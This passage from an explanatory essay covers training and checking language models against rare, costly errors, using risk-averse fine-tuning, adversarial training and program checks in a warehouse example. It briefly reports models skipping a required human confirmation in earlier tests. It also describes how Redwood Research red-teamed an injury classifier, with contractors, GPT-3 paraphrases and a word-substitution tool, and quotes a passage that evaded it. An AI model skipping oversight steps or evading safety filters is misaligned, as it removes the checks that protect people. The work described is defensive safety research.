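|---|---|---|
| 19 misspellings and one wrong state | 0.42 dollars | 40.90 dollars |
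| 600 misspellings | 0.60 dollars | 1 dollar |

To train this way, a program finds the reward threshold below which the worst texts fall and updates the model only on those texts, in proportion to how far each falls short. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts this threshold during training. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) calculate it from each batch. They start with whole batches and gradually narrow them to the worst texts, because a model trained only on failures early on has no good texts to learn from.

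They trained small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without abuse. The method's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was largest on the nastiest openings. However, the score didn't measure whether a continuation agreed with its opening. One opening called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which raised the score for tone but contradicted the reviewer.

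Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of the trained model's costs with the starting model's. They line up both models' costs from lowest to highest, measure the improvement at each point, and require the weighted total of these improvements to reach a set amount. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives the worst-case objective above. With a model of 3 billion parameters, 97 percent of answers were then safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 55 percent for the starting model. The average cost was slightly higher than with Safe RLHF and the answers were less helpful, as one would expect when training concentrates on the worst cases. The same cost model was again used for both training and scoring. On a separate set of hostile prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the new model's answer better in 28.6 percent of cases and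 Safe RLHF's in 24.9 percent, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

None of this helps if the sample doesn't contain the worst error. In a batch of 1,000 instructions, the worst 1 percent may all be misspellings, and training will then concentrate on spelling. False alarms also do more harm here than in ordinary training. In the earlier example, only 18 of the judge's 218 flags were correct. The worst 1 percent of those 10,000 instructions would be 100 flagged texts, and only about eight would contain real errors.

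### Looking for failures on purpose

If an error rarely turns up by chance, a developer can search for it. Christiano's learning model describes how this could work in principle. It assumes a judge, such as a person, who can tell whether any record of a model's inputs and actions is catastrophic. The judge is available during training, before any harm is possible, but is too slow to check each action in use. The developer searches every possible situation for one in which the model fails, adds it to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until no failures remain. If the model can learn the task, this process must end. But there are far too many situations to search, so Christiano proposed replacing the full search with an adversary, a second system that learns to find failures.

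Readers questioned whether training needs to target catastrophes at all, since even a fairly weak system that accepts human correction should know enough to avoid them. That may be true of deliberate choices, but such knowledge protects less against slips. A model can answer correctly that nobody should stack acid and still leave out a "not" once in 10,000 texts.

They also objected to Christiano's assumption that some policy never causes a catastrophe. If the warehouse's records list the acid as towels, no model that relies on them can reliably protect the clerk, and training can't remove harm that starts with a false record. Every policy then fails if it is judged only by outcomes, so the judge has to ask whether the model's decision was bad given what it could read. Christiano's definition is close to this test, since it requires both a terrible decision and plausible inputs.

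Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried the approach in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that Christiano had proposed. A model took three sentences of fan fiction as input and generated the next. The "catastrophe" was a sentence in which a character was injured. A second model, a classifier, estimated the chance of injury, and a program discarded any sentence that scored above about 0.2 percent.

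The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. In one passage that the original classifier wrongly accepted, a character looks at his hand, asks what is wrong with it, and is told, "It's your only one!"

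| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious texts missed in an ordinary sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Failures became harder to find, and the remaining ones seemed milder, though one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier are thin evidence for that. The attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for far greater reliability and expected other kinds of attack to still work.

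The strict threshold caught more injurious texts. The 2,447 injurious texts came from a sample of 100,033, so only about two texts in 100,000 would have been injurious and got past the filter. The filter also discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, yet raters found the remaining ones about as good as unfiltered text. Discarding a good sentence does little harm in a story, which can continue in many ways. But a shipping instruction has one right destination, so a filter that rejected a quarter of correct instructions would make a lot of work for the clerks.

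The experiment found only two misses on each side of the comparison, or three in one of the intermediate rounds, so it couldn't have detected a modest improvement on ordinary stories. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are one later attempt to measure such small rates. Attacks have also become easier to generate. Ziegler and colleagues failed to train a language model as the attacker, but Jones and colleagues had one write 100,000 hostile questions from a single prompt.

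The warehouse would search for orders on which the model is likely to drop a "not", such as those with double negatives or crossed-out handwriting. If the model fails on one in 20 of these, a run of 1,000 samples contains about 50 failures to learn from. That rate doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary orders, so the warehouse still needs the long test.

### Checks outside the model

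An ordinary program can prevent some errors, however rare they are. If the program, instead of the model, fills in the destination by copying it from the order record, the model can't put "Oregon" in that field.

| Check | What it stops | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A program copies the address from the order record | "Oregon" in place of "Maine" | A wrong address in the record, or the record of another order |
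| A program compares the quantity with the order | "400" when the customer ordered 40 | A customer's own typing error |
| A program prints "Do not stack" for every product marked as fragile or dangerous | A dropped "not" | A product with the wrong mark |
| A person compares the text with the order before the truck leaves | Any difference that he or she notices | Errors in the order, and whatever a hurried person approves |

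The comparison needs a source other than the model's own text. The order is a better source than the stock level, because checking against stock catches a wrong quantity only if it exceeds what the warehouse has.

It makes most sense to have a person confirm an instruction just before a step that nobody can undo. If the person catches nine errors in ten, an error rate of one in 10,000 falls to one in 100,000. Someone who has just approved 9,999 correct instructions will probably catch fewer, so the warehouse should require confirmation only for cargo such as acid. A program also has to enforce the confirmation, since models sometimes skip it, as they did in the earlier payment tests.

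### Do checks make weights unnecessary?

For an error that a program can check, the case against weights is strong. A check works from the first day, needs no training samples, and is equally effective on rare and common errors. It also lowers the cost of the error. Suppose a program catches 99.9 percent of wrong states before the truck leaves, and each correction costs 10 cents. By the cost formula, writing "Oregon" then costs 0.001 × 500 + 0.999 × 0.10, or about 60 cents, which is less than the cost of a misspelling. A penalty of 400 would then be far too high for the error. Because checks change the costs, developers should decide on them before calculating the weights.

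But someone has to specify in advance what a check compares. Suppose a customer adds, "The blue cartons are acid, the white ones are only water", and the model swaps the colours in its note to the clerk. The order form has no field for this. The warehouse can add one, but the next customer will mention something else, such as a loading ramp that can't bear a full truck. Language models are useful in this job largely because they can handle such remarks, so a warehouse that moved everything into fixed fields would have little need for a model.

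Free text will therefore always contain some errors that no program checks, and weights still matter for those. They suit mistakes that are common enough to appear in training and minor enough to trade against one another. A moderate weight is also sensible for errors that a check covers, since the order database may be down for an afternoon, and training a model as if the check never failed does little to teach it to get the state right.

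That leaves the note about the blue and white cartons, where a rare mistake could injure someone and no program can detect it. A deliberate search can make the mistake rarer, and a long test can show roughly how rare it has become. If the warehouse can't run 30,000 trials, or if one burn in 10,000 notes is unacceptable, the clerk can read the customer's words instead of the model's version.
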